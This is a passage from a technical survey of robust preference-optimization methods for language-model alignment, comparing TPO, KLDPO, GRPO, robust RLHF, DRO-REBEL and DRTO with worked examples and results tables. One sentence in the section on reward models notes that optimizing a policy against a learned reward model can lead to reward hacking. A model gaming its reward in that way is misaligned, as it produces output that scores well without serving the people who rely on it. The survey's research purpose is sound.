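The best margin is 4.6 at ρ = 0.01, 2.9 at ρ = 0.05, 1.4 at ρ = 0.2, and 0 for ρ ≥ 0.5. How far the policy moves from the reference policy to reach a given margin still depends on β.

By the same arithmetic, the loss for positive margins is identical to cDPO's label smoothing, with ρ as the weight on the opposite label. The two methods differ only on pairs that the model orders wrongly, where TPO applies DPO's full push and smoothing applies a push smaller by ρ. At a margin of −2 and ρ = 0.1, the push is 0.88 for TPO and 0.78 for smoothing. Both methods have the same best margin, so the worst-case derivation mainly gives a new justification for an existing remedy.

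It also lets ρ be interpreted as the share of future judgments that may contradict the labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 5% to 20% for most real annotation noise, which would put the best margin between 2.9 and 1.4. Jian and Yang found that moderate values of ρ helped and overly large ones hurt, and that TPO was more sensitive to this radius than to the other two.

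Suppose again that many annotators compare the sympathetic and the practical answer to the question about stress at work. The table shows the probability the model assigns to the sympathetic answer being preferred, assuming the model can reach any margin. For TPO, each annotator's label is a separate training pair.

| Share preferring sympathy | DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | TPO's label step, ρ = 0.1 |
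|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

The two radii have the same value but different meanings, so only the pattern down each column matters. DPO-PRO limits the model's confidence where people disagree and leaves unanimous pairs unchanged. TPO also limits confidence on unanimous pairs, which hurts if the agreement is real but helps if the annotators all came from one population.

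### From pairs to rankings

Some datasets rank several responses to the same prompt. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, extend the flipped label to a wrong ranking. They use the Plackett–Luce model, a generalization of Bradley–Terry in which people choose the best response from the list, then the best of those left, and so on. Each choice has a probability proportional to e^g, where g = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) is the model's implicit score for a response. The ambiguity set contains every distribution over rankings that keeps the observed one with a probability of at least 1 − ρ. The robust loss is

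(1 − ρ)·(loss of the observed ranking) + ρ·(loss of the worst ranking).

For two responses, this is exactly TPO's label loss.

A list of 10 responses has about 3.6 million possible rankings, but finding the worst one only takes a sort. The loss of a ranking is

−Σ gᵢ + Σᵢ log(sum of e^g over the responses not yet chosen before step i).

The first sum is the same for every order. The second is largest when the lowest-scoring responses come first, because the highest scores then remain at each step. So the worst ranking sorts the responses by ascending current score. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.72 for the descending order and 3.72 for the ascending order. If the observed ranking is the descending one, the robust loss at ρ = 0.05 is 0.87.

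The uncertainty set treats all wrong rankings as equally close to the observed one. But an annotator is far more likely to swap two similar responses than to reverse the whole list, so the worst case is a mistake people rarely make.

Wu, Qian and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, where each prompt has four ranked responses. They corrupted some of the training rankings, either by swapping the two neighboring responses with the closest scores or by moving a lower-ranked response to the top. They then measured Kendall's τ between the model's ranking and the clean reference. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The results are for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

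| Training rankings | No robustness | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Close pair swapped in 40% | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Close pair swapped in all | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong response on top in 40% | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong response on top in all | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

A radius of ρ = 0.05 slightly improves results under every kind of corruption and slightly worsens them on clean data. The gain is largest when every ranking has the wrong response on top, though a τ of 0.146 is still poor. At ρ = 0.10 the method does worse than no robustness in all five rows, so a trainer who slightly overestimates the noise may lose the benefit.

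They also tested the method with candidate answers generated by the current policy and ranked by a reward model. Without robustness, using four candidates did not consistently work better than using two, perhaps because the reward model has to make finer distinctions. For Qwen3-8B with four candidates, the reward model ranked the trained model's answer above the starting model's on 65.6% of prompts without robustness, 65.2% at ρ = 0.02 and 71.9% at ρ = 0.05.

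### Prompts that move in embedding space

For prompts, TPO uses a Wasserstein ball in the space of token embeddings. The cost of a change is half the squared distance between the old and the new prompt embeddings, and changing a response has an infinite cost. As with WDPO, a dual formula turns the worst case into a search for each training pair:

max over δ of [robust label loss at the prompt embedding h + δ − (γ/2)·‖δ‖²].

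Jian and Yang fix the penalty γ in advance instead of solving for it, and they limit the length of each δ to √(2ρ). This per-prompt limit makes the set smaller than the Wasserstein ball, which restricts only the average movement and would let one prompt move far if others don't move.

The trained model and the reference policy receive the same altered prompt for both the preferred and the rejected response, so the search correctly finds nothing to exploit at the start of training. The description of WDPO does not make clear whether the same is true of its search.

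The algorithm looks for δ by gradient ascent from zero, and the experiments use a single step with a step size of 0.001. The penalty's gradient is zero at δ = 0, so γ has no effect on that step. The radius matters only if the step is longer than √(2ρ). This requires an input gradient with norm above 141 at ρ = 0.01, the largest value tested, and above 14 at ρ = 0.0001, the smallest. For smaller gradients, prompts move by the step size times the gradient, regardless of the radius. This may explain why performance in the sensitivity test first rose with the prompt radius and then quickly leveled off.

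When the limit does not bind, the step has nearly the same effect as WDPO's penalty on the squared gradient. To first order, training on the altered prompt adds to the loss 0.0005 times the squared gradient with respect to the prompt. This coefficient is a tenth of the smallest value Xu and colleagues report for WDPO. TPO gets this effect without computing second derivatives, so it needs less compute than WDPO.

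Jian and Yang acknowledge that movements in embedding space may miss some of the ways real prompts vary, and suggest replacing tokens or paraphrasing the text instead. The earlier objections to embedding distance also apply here, except that the responses stay fixed, so a small change can't rewrite good advice as bad advice. But a small change to the prompt can still make the recorded label wrong.

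### Worst-case mixes of known groups

If a trainer knows which group each annotator belongs to, they can limit the uncertainty to the group proportions. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces group robust preference optimization (GRPO), which minimizes the DPO loss of whichever group has the highest average loss. This is the same as minimizing the worst-case loss over all possible mixes of the groups, including those with only one group.

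GRPO also adds the group's name or description to the prompt. Suppose one group prefers the sympathetic answer and another the practical one. If the model doesn't know which group is asking, any margin toward one group's answer raises the other group's loss, so the lowest possible worst-group loss is log 2, at a margin of 0. If the prompt contains the group, the model can give each group the answer it prefers and reduce both losses toward zero. The worst-case weights then matter mainly when one group's preferences are harder to learn or have less data. But the model needs the same information in deployment, and a service may not know its users' groups or may have good reasons not to ask.

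The training algorithm keeps one weight per group and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a preference pair at random from the dataset.
2. Multiply the weight of its group by an exponential of the pair's loss, scaled up for small groups so that they aren't at a disadvantage for appearing less often.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Take a gradient step on the pair, scaled by its group's weight and again by the group's size.

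A group's weight therefore depends on its accumulated loss, not on the loss of a single pair. This is the main protection against labeling errors compared with KLDPO, because a mislabeled pair raises its group's weight only a little, and the other pairs in the group share the increase.

Minimizing only the worst group's loss can work poorly when groups differ in how much their members agree. Suppose several people in one group label each question and always split evenly. That group's average loss can never fall below 0.69. If the members of a second group always agree, its loss also starts at 0.69, but learning its preferences doesn't lower the worst-group loss, so the objective doesn't reward learning them. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative and may lower average performance, and they offer a version with a parameter that trades off worst-case against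 average loss.

In simulations with two groups and 300 preference pairs, GRPO had a lower worst-group loss than DPO. It also beat the simpler method of weighting each pair inversely to its group's size, most clearly when the groups differed in both preferences and size. Ramesh and colleagues say that GRPO has no significant advantage when the groups are similar in size and difficulty.

Their language model test trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They used five countries (Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan). The preferred response was the most popular answer in a country, and the rejected one was a random other answer. They replaced the DPO loss with a squared loss called IPO. Over five runs, the robust version had a lower loss and a higher accuracy on the worst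 group than ordinary IPO, and the gap between groups was smaller. This is evidence that group weighting can help a real language model, though not specifically with the DPO loss. Using only the most popular answer also removes the disagreement within each country, so the test doesn't show how the method affects people who hold a minority view in their country.

### TPO's limit on group weights and the combined algorithm

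TPO limits how far the group proportions can move. Half the sum of the absolute changes in the groups' shares must not exceed a radius ρ_ω. At ρ_ω = 0.2, a group with 3% of the pairs can get up to 23% of the weight, and a group with 40% keeps at least 20%. The agreeing group in the example above therefore still counts. If ρ_ω is large enough to allow any mix, and the label and prompt radii are zero, TPO's objective reduces to GRPO's worst-group loss.

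The groups need not be known in advance. In one benchmark, Jian and Yang sorted the pairs into six groups by clustering the embeddings of prompts and responses. On UltraFeedback, they used the dataset's own categories. The clusters may have little to do with who annotated the pairs, so clustering protects more against a change in topics than a change in annotators.

One training step of TPO combines the three parts:

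1. For each pair, alter the prompt embedding in the direction that raises the robust label loss.
2. Average the resulting losses within each group.
3. Raise the weights of groups with high losses, then move the weights to the closest mix that the group radius allows.
4. Hold the altered prompts and the group weights constant, and take a gradient step on the weighted loss.

On a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, group weighting added about 3.5 minutes to training time, the prompt step added another 10 minutes, and the label penalty added about 1 minute. Jian and Yang prove that the trained parameters converge at a rate set by the smallest group. In their own tests on small models, TPO had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared.

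Separate radii are useful only if the trainer has some idea of how large each kind of shift will be. Jian and Yang chose theirs by average accuracy on validation pairs with the same prompts, labels and group mix as the training data. In their test of group shift, the group shares changed from 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% to equal shares, a distance of about 0.32. The largest group radius they tried was 0.2, so the uncertainty set never contained that shift.

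## Putting robustness in the reward model or the reinforcement learning step

The methods above all change the loss on responses recorded before training began. On a competing view, the errors that matter occur on responses that the new policy writes. Take the earlier pair, whose responses start at log-probabilities of −42 and −40, and suppose that training lowers these to −43 and −48. The log-ratio gap is now 7, so at β = 0.1 the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.40. But both responses have become less likely, and the lost probability has gone to other responses that nobody labeled. Reweighting the recorded pairs can't show whether those responses are good.

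RLHF does score such responses, because the policy writes new ones during training and a reward model grades them. Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, argue that this makes RLHF the better place to optimize for the worst case. They say that DPO's implicit reward is brittle on new kinds of prompts, and that an explicit reward model is more likely to generalize because it learns to predict differences between responses. That reason is weak, since DPO fits the same differences with the same loss. The reward model also learns from recorded pairs, so its errors on new responses are just as unknown as DPO's, and optimizing against it can lead to reward hacking. The extra stage also takes more compute.

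### A worst case in each stage

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, build a worst case into both stages of RLHF. The reward model r minimizes

max over D of E_D[log(1 + e^(−(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))))].

The policy π then maximizes

min over D of E[r̂(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))], with prompts x from D and responses y from π.

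Here r̂ is the fitted reward model, and D ranges over all distributions within total variation distance ρ of the training data. TPO uses the same distance for group shares. Mandal and colleagues also apply this kind of worst case to the DPO loss, which gives a direct competitor to KLDPO.

Within a batch, the worst case moves a total weight of ρ from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest loss. For the four pairs with margins 3, 1, 0 and −2 and ρ = 0.25, the weights become 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the average loss rises from 0.80 to 1.32. In a batch of 16 at ρ = 0.2, one pair gets 26% of the weight and the three with the lowest losses get none. No pair can exceed its equal share by more than ρ, a cap that KLDPO lacks. But a single mislabeled pair can receive all the extra weight. If 10% of the labels are wrong, about 81% of batches of 16 contain at least one mislabeled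 pair.

Neither stage deals with a reward model that misjudges new responses. The first stage reweights recorded pairs, much as KLDPO does. The second uses the policy's own responses, but it varies only the prompts when finding the worst case and assumes r̂ is correct. If r̂ overrates long answers on every prompt, changing the mix of prompts doesn't correct the error.

The policy stage has another weakness, because it compares rewards across prompts. The Bradley–Terry model fixes rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so the reward model's training doesn't determine whether a score of 5 on one prompt is better than a score of 1 on another. Suppose the two possible answers to a coding question score 6 and 5, and those to a medical question score 1 and 0. If the policy gives the worse coding answer and the better medical one, the robust step moves weight to the medical question, where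 the policy can't improve. Ordinary RLHF doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt doesn't change which policy is best.

### How much the robust stages gained

Mandal and colleagues trained on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, which combines several public preference datasets. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The table shows accuracy in percent, with standard errors over five runs, for reward models built on Gemma-2B.

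| Radius ρ | All categories | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 66.8 ± 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 68.9 ± 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 71.4 ± 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 52.1 ± 7.3 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 44.7 ± 10.9 |

The best overall gain is 0.6 points, about the size of the standard errors, while the gain on reasoning is 4.6 points. With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, overall accuracy fell from 79.3% to 78.8% at ρ = 0.2. Mandal and colleagues also report a gain of 23.4 points on one set of math problems, but it comes from a single run at ρ = 0.4. Over five runs, models trained with that radius scored 15 points below ordinary training on reasoning tasks.

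For the policy stage, they replaced the algorithm in their theory with a reweighted version of PPO and trained it on 5,000 items. They tested it on two datasets unlike the training data, HHH Alignment and MT-Bench. With a radius of ρ = 0.1, the Gemma policy's scores rose from 66.9% with ordinary PPO to 68.1% on HHH Alignment, and from 59.9% to 61.6% on MT-Bench. At the other radii, its scores stayed within about a point of ordinary PPO. The Mistral policy improved far more, from 42.1% to 57.4% and from 31.3% to 57.8%. But the ordinary PPO policy for Mistral scored below the 50% expected from choosing between two responses at random, so its training had probably failed.

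Robust DPO had the steadiest gains. With Mistral, accuracy on HHH Alignment rose from 75.5% to 80.6% at ρ = 0.4. With Gemma, accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data also rose, from 60.9% to 64.4% at ρ = 0.8. Protection against a shift should not improve accuracy on unshifted data, so the reweighting may have made the model learn faster. Even at ρ = 1, where each step uses only the worst pair in the batch, accuracy on the unshifted data was 64.5%, although accuracy on HHH Alignment fell below that of ordinary DPO.

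### Robust regression on reward differences

*REBEL* (2024) introduces a reinforcement learning method that does without the extra networks and heuristics of PPO. In each round, the current policy π_t writes two responses, y₁ and y₂, to each prompt, and a reward model supplies the difference Δr = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). Let h be the log-ratio gap of y₁ over y₂, with π_t as the reference policy. Training then minimizes

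(h/η − Δr)².

Since 1/η plays the role of β, h/η is a margin. The method fits it to the reward difference Δr, so the best margin is finite, whereas DPO's loss on a single label has no finite best margin. But the reference policy changes after every round. If each round is solved exactly with the same rewards, the policy after T rounds is proportional to π₀ · e^(Tηr), which is the RLHF solution with β = 1/(Tη). The number of rounds therefore determines how far the policy moves from π₀.

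Sahu and Wells's DRO-REBEL minimizes the worst-case average of this loss over a ball around each round's new pairs. They derive three versions. The Wasserstein version adds a gradient penalty like WDPO's, the KL version uses KLDPO's exponential weights at a fixed temperature τ, and the third version uses a χ² ball.

The KL version can make errors in the reward model worse. At the start of a round h is zero, so a pair's loss is Δr² and its weight is proportional to e^(Δr²/τ). At τ = 2, a pair with a reward difference of 3 gets 55 times the weight of a pair with a difference of 1. A large difference may be real, but if it comes from a response that the reward model badly overrates, the method gives the most weight to an error. Later in the round, the weight shifts to the pairs that are still far from their targets.

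The Wasserstein version could in principle protect against wrong rewards, because Sahu and Wells treat the reward difference as part of the example. But if only the reward differences can move, the robust loss and the ordinary loss are minimized by the same model. Let e be the root mean square of h/η − Δr over the pairs. Moving the reward differences by a root mean square of ρ can raise e to at most e + ρ, so the robust loss is (e + ρ)². The model that minimizes this also minimizes e², the ordinary loss. Any benefit must therefore come from altering the text, where the earlier doubts about embedding distance apply.

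The χ² version searches for a single number u at each step, so it can work with a chosen radius ε instead of a fixed temperature. Sahu and Wells write the robust loss as the minimum over u of

u + √(2ε) · √(average of the squared excess of each loss over u).

The paper's own definition of the χ² ball requires the factor √(1 + ε) instead of √(2ε). At ε = 0.1, these are 1.05 and 0.45. With a factor below 1, the expression falls without limit as u becomes more negative, so it has no minimum. The experiments must have used a corrected formula, a radius of at least 0.5, or a limited range for u.

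In one experiment, they trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on a reward that mixed scores for anger and fear in fixed proportions, then tested it on other mixes. The χ² version's reward was the most stable as the mix changed. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model on pairs of quality scores and tested it on five scores, three of them not used in training. The robust REBEL versions did better on those three than KLDPO and WDPO did.

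### Worst cases over parts of a response

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) reweights parts of responses instead of whole examples, because a long answer can go wrong in just one place. Its method, DRTO, builds on reinforced token optimization (RTO), which runs PPO with a reward for every token. RTO first trains a DPO model. Each token's reward is then a multiple of how much DPO raised that token's log-probability, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, with a reward model's score added at the last token. Mistakes that DPO learns from the recorded preference pairs therefore become part of the reward.

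One DRTO step works as follows:

1. The current policy writes responses, and PPO assigns each token a loss.
2. The algorithm cuts each response into at most eight spans of at least 16 tokens. It places the cuts at tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 5%, since these often mark the start of a new reasoning step.
3. It averages the token losses within each span, giving every response the same total weight.
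4. It finds the worst reweighting of the spans within a KL or χ² ball and trains on the reweighted loss.

For the KL ball, the algorithm solves for the temperature at every step, so the stated radius holds within the batch. For the χ² ball, the robust loss has the closed form

mean span loss + √ρ · (standard deviation of the span losses).

This formula is exact unless it would give some span a negative weight. At ρ = 0.1, the setting in the experiments, that requires a loss more than 3.2 standard deviations below the mean. Jin and colleagues set the KL radius to 0.01. For small radii the KL worst case is roughly the mean plus √(2ρ) standard deviations, so the KL version adds 0.14 standard deviations and the χ² version adds 0.32. The χ² version therefore reweights more than twice as strongly, which matters when comparing their results.

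At the start of a PPO update, a token's loss is the negative of its advantage, an estimate of how much better the token did than expected. DRTO therefore gives extra weight to the spans that the reward signal scores lowest, so the policy learns more from its bad steps than from its good ones. This helps if the reward signal locates the mistakes correctly.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 math samples and Qwen3-8B on 5,000 coding prompts. The table shows accuracy in percent.

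| Test | DPO | RTO | DRTO, χ² | DRTO, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 73.9 | 73.2 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| GSM8K, step-by-step prompt | 76.4 | 74.4 | 79.5 | 77.4 |
| GSM8K in Spanish | 66.4 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 20.1 | 18.0 | 22.4 | 18.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 20.7 | 26.3 | 27.3 | 26.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 78.1 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 85.4 |
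| MBPP (coding) | 70.6 | 60.6 | 69.0 | 70.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 24.1 | 37.8 | 40.0 | 40.5 |

DRTO with the χ² ball beats RTO on all eight tests, but each result comes from a single training run, and the gain on MATH-500 is 22 problems. The largest math gain is on GSM8K, which Jin and colleagues call the test closest to the training data, while the gain on its Spanish version is only 0.8 points. Plain supervised fine-tuning also beat RTO on MBPP and LiveCodeBench, scoring 69.4% and 40.5%, so DRTO's gains there mostly close that gap. When Jin and colleagues trained on GSM8K's own training problems, RTO scored 80.2% and the two DRTO versions scored 80.1% and 79.8%.

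Weighting spans instead of whole responses raised the χ² version's score on MATH-500 from 18.6% to 22.4%, but raised the KL version's only from 18.6% to 18.8%. Replacing RTO's token rewards with PPO's single reward per response reduced the χ² score to 14.2%.

### Several reward functions, or none

A trainer can also take the worst case over reward functions instead of data distributions. According to Sahu and Wells, MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, fits a mixture of reward models to diverse preferences and then trains the policy with a max-min objective. Suppose one group of users gives the sympathetic answer about stress at work a reward of 1 and the practical answer 0, and another group does the opposite. If the first group is 80% of the annotators, the average reward is 0.8 for the sympathetic answer and 0.2 for the practical one. The max-min policy gives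 each answer half the time, because any other split leaves one group with an expected reward below 0.5. This protects the minority more than KLDPO does, but because group size no longer matters, a small cluster of careless annotators could influence the policy as much as everyone else combined.

An ensemble of reward models can also produce an uncertainty penalty. In its simplest form, the policy's reward is the ensemble's mean score minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Suppose five models give an ordinary response scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and an odd one scores of −1, 0, 2, 3 and 4. The odd response has the higher mean, 1.6 against 1.0, but after subtracting one standard deviation it scores −0.25 and the ordinary response scores 0.94. Of the approaches here, this deals most directly with a reward model's errors on new responses, because it lowers the reward where the models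 disagree. The penalty fails when the models share an error, as they may if all of them learned from annotators who preferred longer answers. Mandal and colleagues cite work by Ramé and colleagues in which averaging several reward models into one did better on unfamiliar data than an ensemble of predictions.

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) drops the reward function because a single score per response can't represent cyclic preferences. It starts with a finite set of candidate responses and, for each pair, an estimated probability that people prefer one to the other. The policy maximizes its win rate, with a penalty for leaving the reference policy, against the worst competing policy and the worst probabilities within a KL ball. All pairs share one KL budget, whereas DPO-PRO gives each pair its own. Lowering a probability from 0.55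 to 0.5 uses a KL divergence of about 0.005, while lowering one from 0.9 to 0.5 uses about 0.51, so the worst case can erase narrow preferences with much less of the budget. The objective therefore discourages responses that win only by small margins.

This makes the problem harder and requires many more estimates. Ten candidates require 45 probabilities, and since the exact inner problem can be intractable, Ahmed and colleagues solve a proxy instead. They report that outside language-model judges preferred the robust policy to its non-robust counterpart in five of six summarization set-ups, but say that the experiments do not verify their guarantee.

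### Comparing the placements

| Placement | Responses in the loss | What the worst case varies | What it takes as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO, WDPO | Recorded | Weights or embeddings of recorded pairs | Labels |
| Robust reward model | Recorded | Weights of recorded pairs | Labels |
| Robust policy stage | The policy's own | Mix of prompts | Reward model |
| DRO-REBEL | The policy's own | Weights or content of new pairs | Mostly the reward model |
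| DRTO | The policy's own | Weights of spans | Token rewards |
| Max-min over reward functions | The policy's own | Which reward function applies | The set of reward functions |

The methods that use the policy's own responses take longer to train. On a machine with eight H100 processors, Mandal and colleagues needed 5 hours for DPO on 400,000 pairs, 6 hours for a reward model on the same data, and 10 minutes for PPO on 5,000 items. If PPO's time grows in proportion to the data, 400,000 items would take about 13 hours, and the reward model and PPO together would take nearly four times as long as DPO. In the math experiments of Jin and colleagues, DPO took 2 hours and 7 minutes, RTO 10 hours, and DRTO about 11 hours and 40 minutes. An ensemble multiplies the compute needed for the reward model by the number of members.

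Few experiments directly compare different places to add robustness. Mandal and colleagues found that robust DPO outperformed robust PPO on unfamiliar data, but their DPO runs had 80 times as many training items. Jin and colleagues' main comparison included ordinary DPO but not a robust version.

Sahu and Wells compared the two kinds of method directly. For each prompt in HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, they sampled ten responses, scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM, and paired the best with the worst. The table shows the percentage of pairs in Anthropic's dialogue data that had a positive log-ratio gap after training.

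| Method | LLaMA, 1 billion parameters | LLaMA, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| WDPO | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| KLDPO | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| DRO-REBEL, Wasserstein | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| DRO-REBEL, KL | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| DRO-REBEL, χ² | 77.3 | 78.0 |

The robust REBEL versions have the highest scores, with reported uncertainties of 1.1 to 1.4 points. But KL reweighting helps both methods about equally, adding 2.0 and 2.5 points to DPO and 2.6 and 2.3 points to REBEL. KLDPO scores slightly above ordinary REBEL. KL DRO-REBEL scores about 2 points above KLDPO, which is close to REBEL's lead over DPO without any robustness.

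The DPO methods in this test also trained on freshly sampled responses labeled by a reward model, so they were not limited to old recorded responses, the problem that motivates moving robustness into the reward model or the reinforcement learning step. The measure uses only recorded pairs from Anthropic's data, so a policy could score well on it while writing worse answers.

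## Which real shifts the ambiguity sets contain

The robust loss limits the average loss in deployment only if the deployment distribution lies inside the ambiguity set. For a KL ball this is easy to check, because the smallest radius that contains a shift is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one. Some realistic shifts need only a small radius, while others lie outside the ball at any radius.

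### Groups that grow

Suppose a group supplies a share a of the preference pairs, and its share rises to b in deployment. If the people and prompts within each group stay the same, the price is

b·log(b/a) + (1 − b)·log((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

Raising a group's share of the data from 10% to 30% gives a KL divergence of 0.15 from the original distribution. Moving all the weight to a group whose original share is a gives a divergence of log(1/a), which is 2.3 for a tenth of the data and 4.6 for a hundredth. The divergence is larger if the mix of examples within the group also changes.

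A ball with a radius of 0.15 also contains every other reweighting within that distance, and most of them don't follow group lines. Any 1% of the pairs can grow to 10% of the weight, and the worst case can drop the easiest 14% of the pairs. A trainer who expects only one group to triple must still train against all of these shifts. If the groups are known, TPO's limit on group shares contains the same shift at a radius of 0.2 and keeps the relative weights within each group fixed.

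With a small annotator pool, some group shifts require a very large KL radius. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, count only 115 annotators behind the 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's dialogue data, with one annotator per prompt. If each had labeled equally many pairs, covering a deployment population that shared one annotator's preferences would require a radius of log 115, about 4.7.

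### Prompts and answers that the data lack

In the same comparison of datasets, Anthropic's data has no non-English comparisons, so no KL ball around it contains a population that writes in French. PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from 75 countries, has about 1%, and Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected, has 66%. Moving from 1% to 66% requires a KL radius of 2.4, which is finite, but about 270 comparisons would then account for two thirds of the loss. At that radius, the worst case could also put all the weight on any 9% of the pairs.

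*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies WildChat, a log of prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. The paper divides 479,000 English conversations into slices by date, by region and by type of user (how early someone joined and how many prompts they sent per day). It measures the shift between each pair of slices with MAUVE, which sorts prompt embeddings into clusters and compares how often each cluster occurs in the two slices. A score near 1 means that the slices look alike. Seegmiller and Preum also fine-tuned models on one slice and tested them on prompts from the other, using GPT-4o to judge their answers against those of a model trained on data from the test slice.

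| Change between training and test | MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later dates | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Different region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Random splits of the data had a MAUVE of 0.96, so all three shifts are real. But the size of a shift doesn't predict the damage well. The change of user type is smaller than the change of date by this measure, yet its loss rate is twice as high. One reason is that the two models in the date comparison share training data, since the competitor trains on all earlier months plus the recent ones. Repetition may also help the competitor in the other two rows, because some heavy users sent many variations of one template.

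Culture alone is unlikely to explain the regional result, a MAUVE of 0.05, because five of the nine regions are American states. A few heavy users could dominate a region's sample. One of the example prompts from Paris is in French, although the study meant to include only English.

MAUVE compares each set of prompts with mixtures of the two, so its scores stay finite even when one set contains prompts that the other lacks and the KL divergence is infinite. The scores therefore can't be used as KL radii. The study also covers supervised fine-tuning on prompts and model answers, without preference labels. Still, it suggests that the breadth of the dataset matters more than the radius. If a dataset mixes nine regions equally, a KL radius of log 9, about 2.2, is enough to include a shift to any one of them. If it covers only one region, many prompts from elsewhere may be missing, and no KL radius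 would include a shift to those prompts.

Missing answers are harder to notice than missing prompts. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, someone tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users want an answer that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model generating the candidate answers writes only secular ones, no annotator can choose a religious answer, and the label records only which secular answer the annotator preferred.

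Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among responses written to express different values. Their choices varied widely within every country. In English, answers from 21 language models matched only 41% of the participants' preference scores. When a model generated four candidates for a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. If a user prefers traditional values and neither response in a pair expresses them, reweighting the dataset or flipping labels can't add a response that does.

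Zhang and colleagues addressed this by changing the candidates. They asked one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single output, and trained models toward particular values with several methods, including DPO. Models trained on ordinary samples beat their starting points about as often as chance, while those trained on the diverse candidates won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. An automated judge both labeled the data and scored the results, so these figures show what the methods can learn from the candidates, not how satisfied users would be.

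### Populations that prefer the other answer

Whether KLDPO covers the reversed preferences in the opening figure of Xu and colleagues depends on which distribution the ball surrounds.

In their theory, the ball surrounds the nominal distribution, in which the Bradley–Terry model gives both labels some probability. If a share p of the training population prefers the first response, and in deployment only 1 − p do, the price on that pair is

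(2p − 1)·log(p/(1 − p)).

Reversing an 80/20 split to 20/80 gives a KL divergence of 0.83, and reversing 95/5 gives 2.65. The divergence is proportional to the share of the data affected, so an 80/20 reversal on one topic in ten gives 0.083, about half the divergence from tripling a 10% group.

In the algorithm, the ball is centered on the dataset, which records one label for each pair and so gives the other label zero probability. Reweighting the pairs can't flip a label, so the test population in the figure lies outside the ball at every radius. Xu and colleagues' formula for the worst-case weights is correct, but it covers a smaller set of populations than the figure does.

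Datasets with several labels per pair would narrow this gap. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the three to five annotators for each pair in HelpSteer2 disagreed about which response was better on 24% of pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Xu and colleagues used HelpSteer2's prompts but took their labels from a reward model. With the human labels, the ball would have included both choices on about a quarter of the pairs, but still no reversals on unanimous pairs.

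Similar comparisons can also substitute for repeated labels if the model treats them alike. If 20% of the labels on many questions about stress favor the practical answer, giving those labels more weight has the same effect as changing people's preferences on each question, and it requires an ambiguity set of the same size as in the theory.

As with a fixed τ, the trained model doesn't adopt the preferences of a reversed population, even if that population is inside the ball. The table uses one question on which 80% of annotators prefer the sympathetic answer, and it assumes a true KL ball with both labels present. Gradual drift uses the same calculation with a smaller change, as in the second and third rows.

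| Radius | Lowest share for sympathy in the ball | Loss if 80% still prefer it | Loss if 60% do | Loss if 20% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 80% | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| 0.028 | 70% | 0.53 | 0.70 | 1.03 |
| 0.105 | 60% | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 0.223 or more | 50% or less | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

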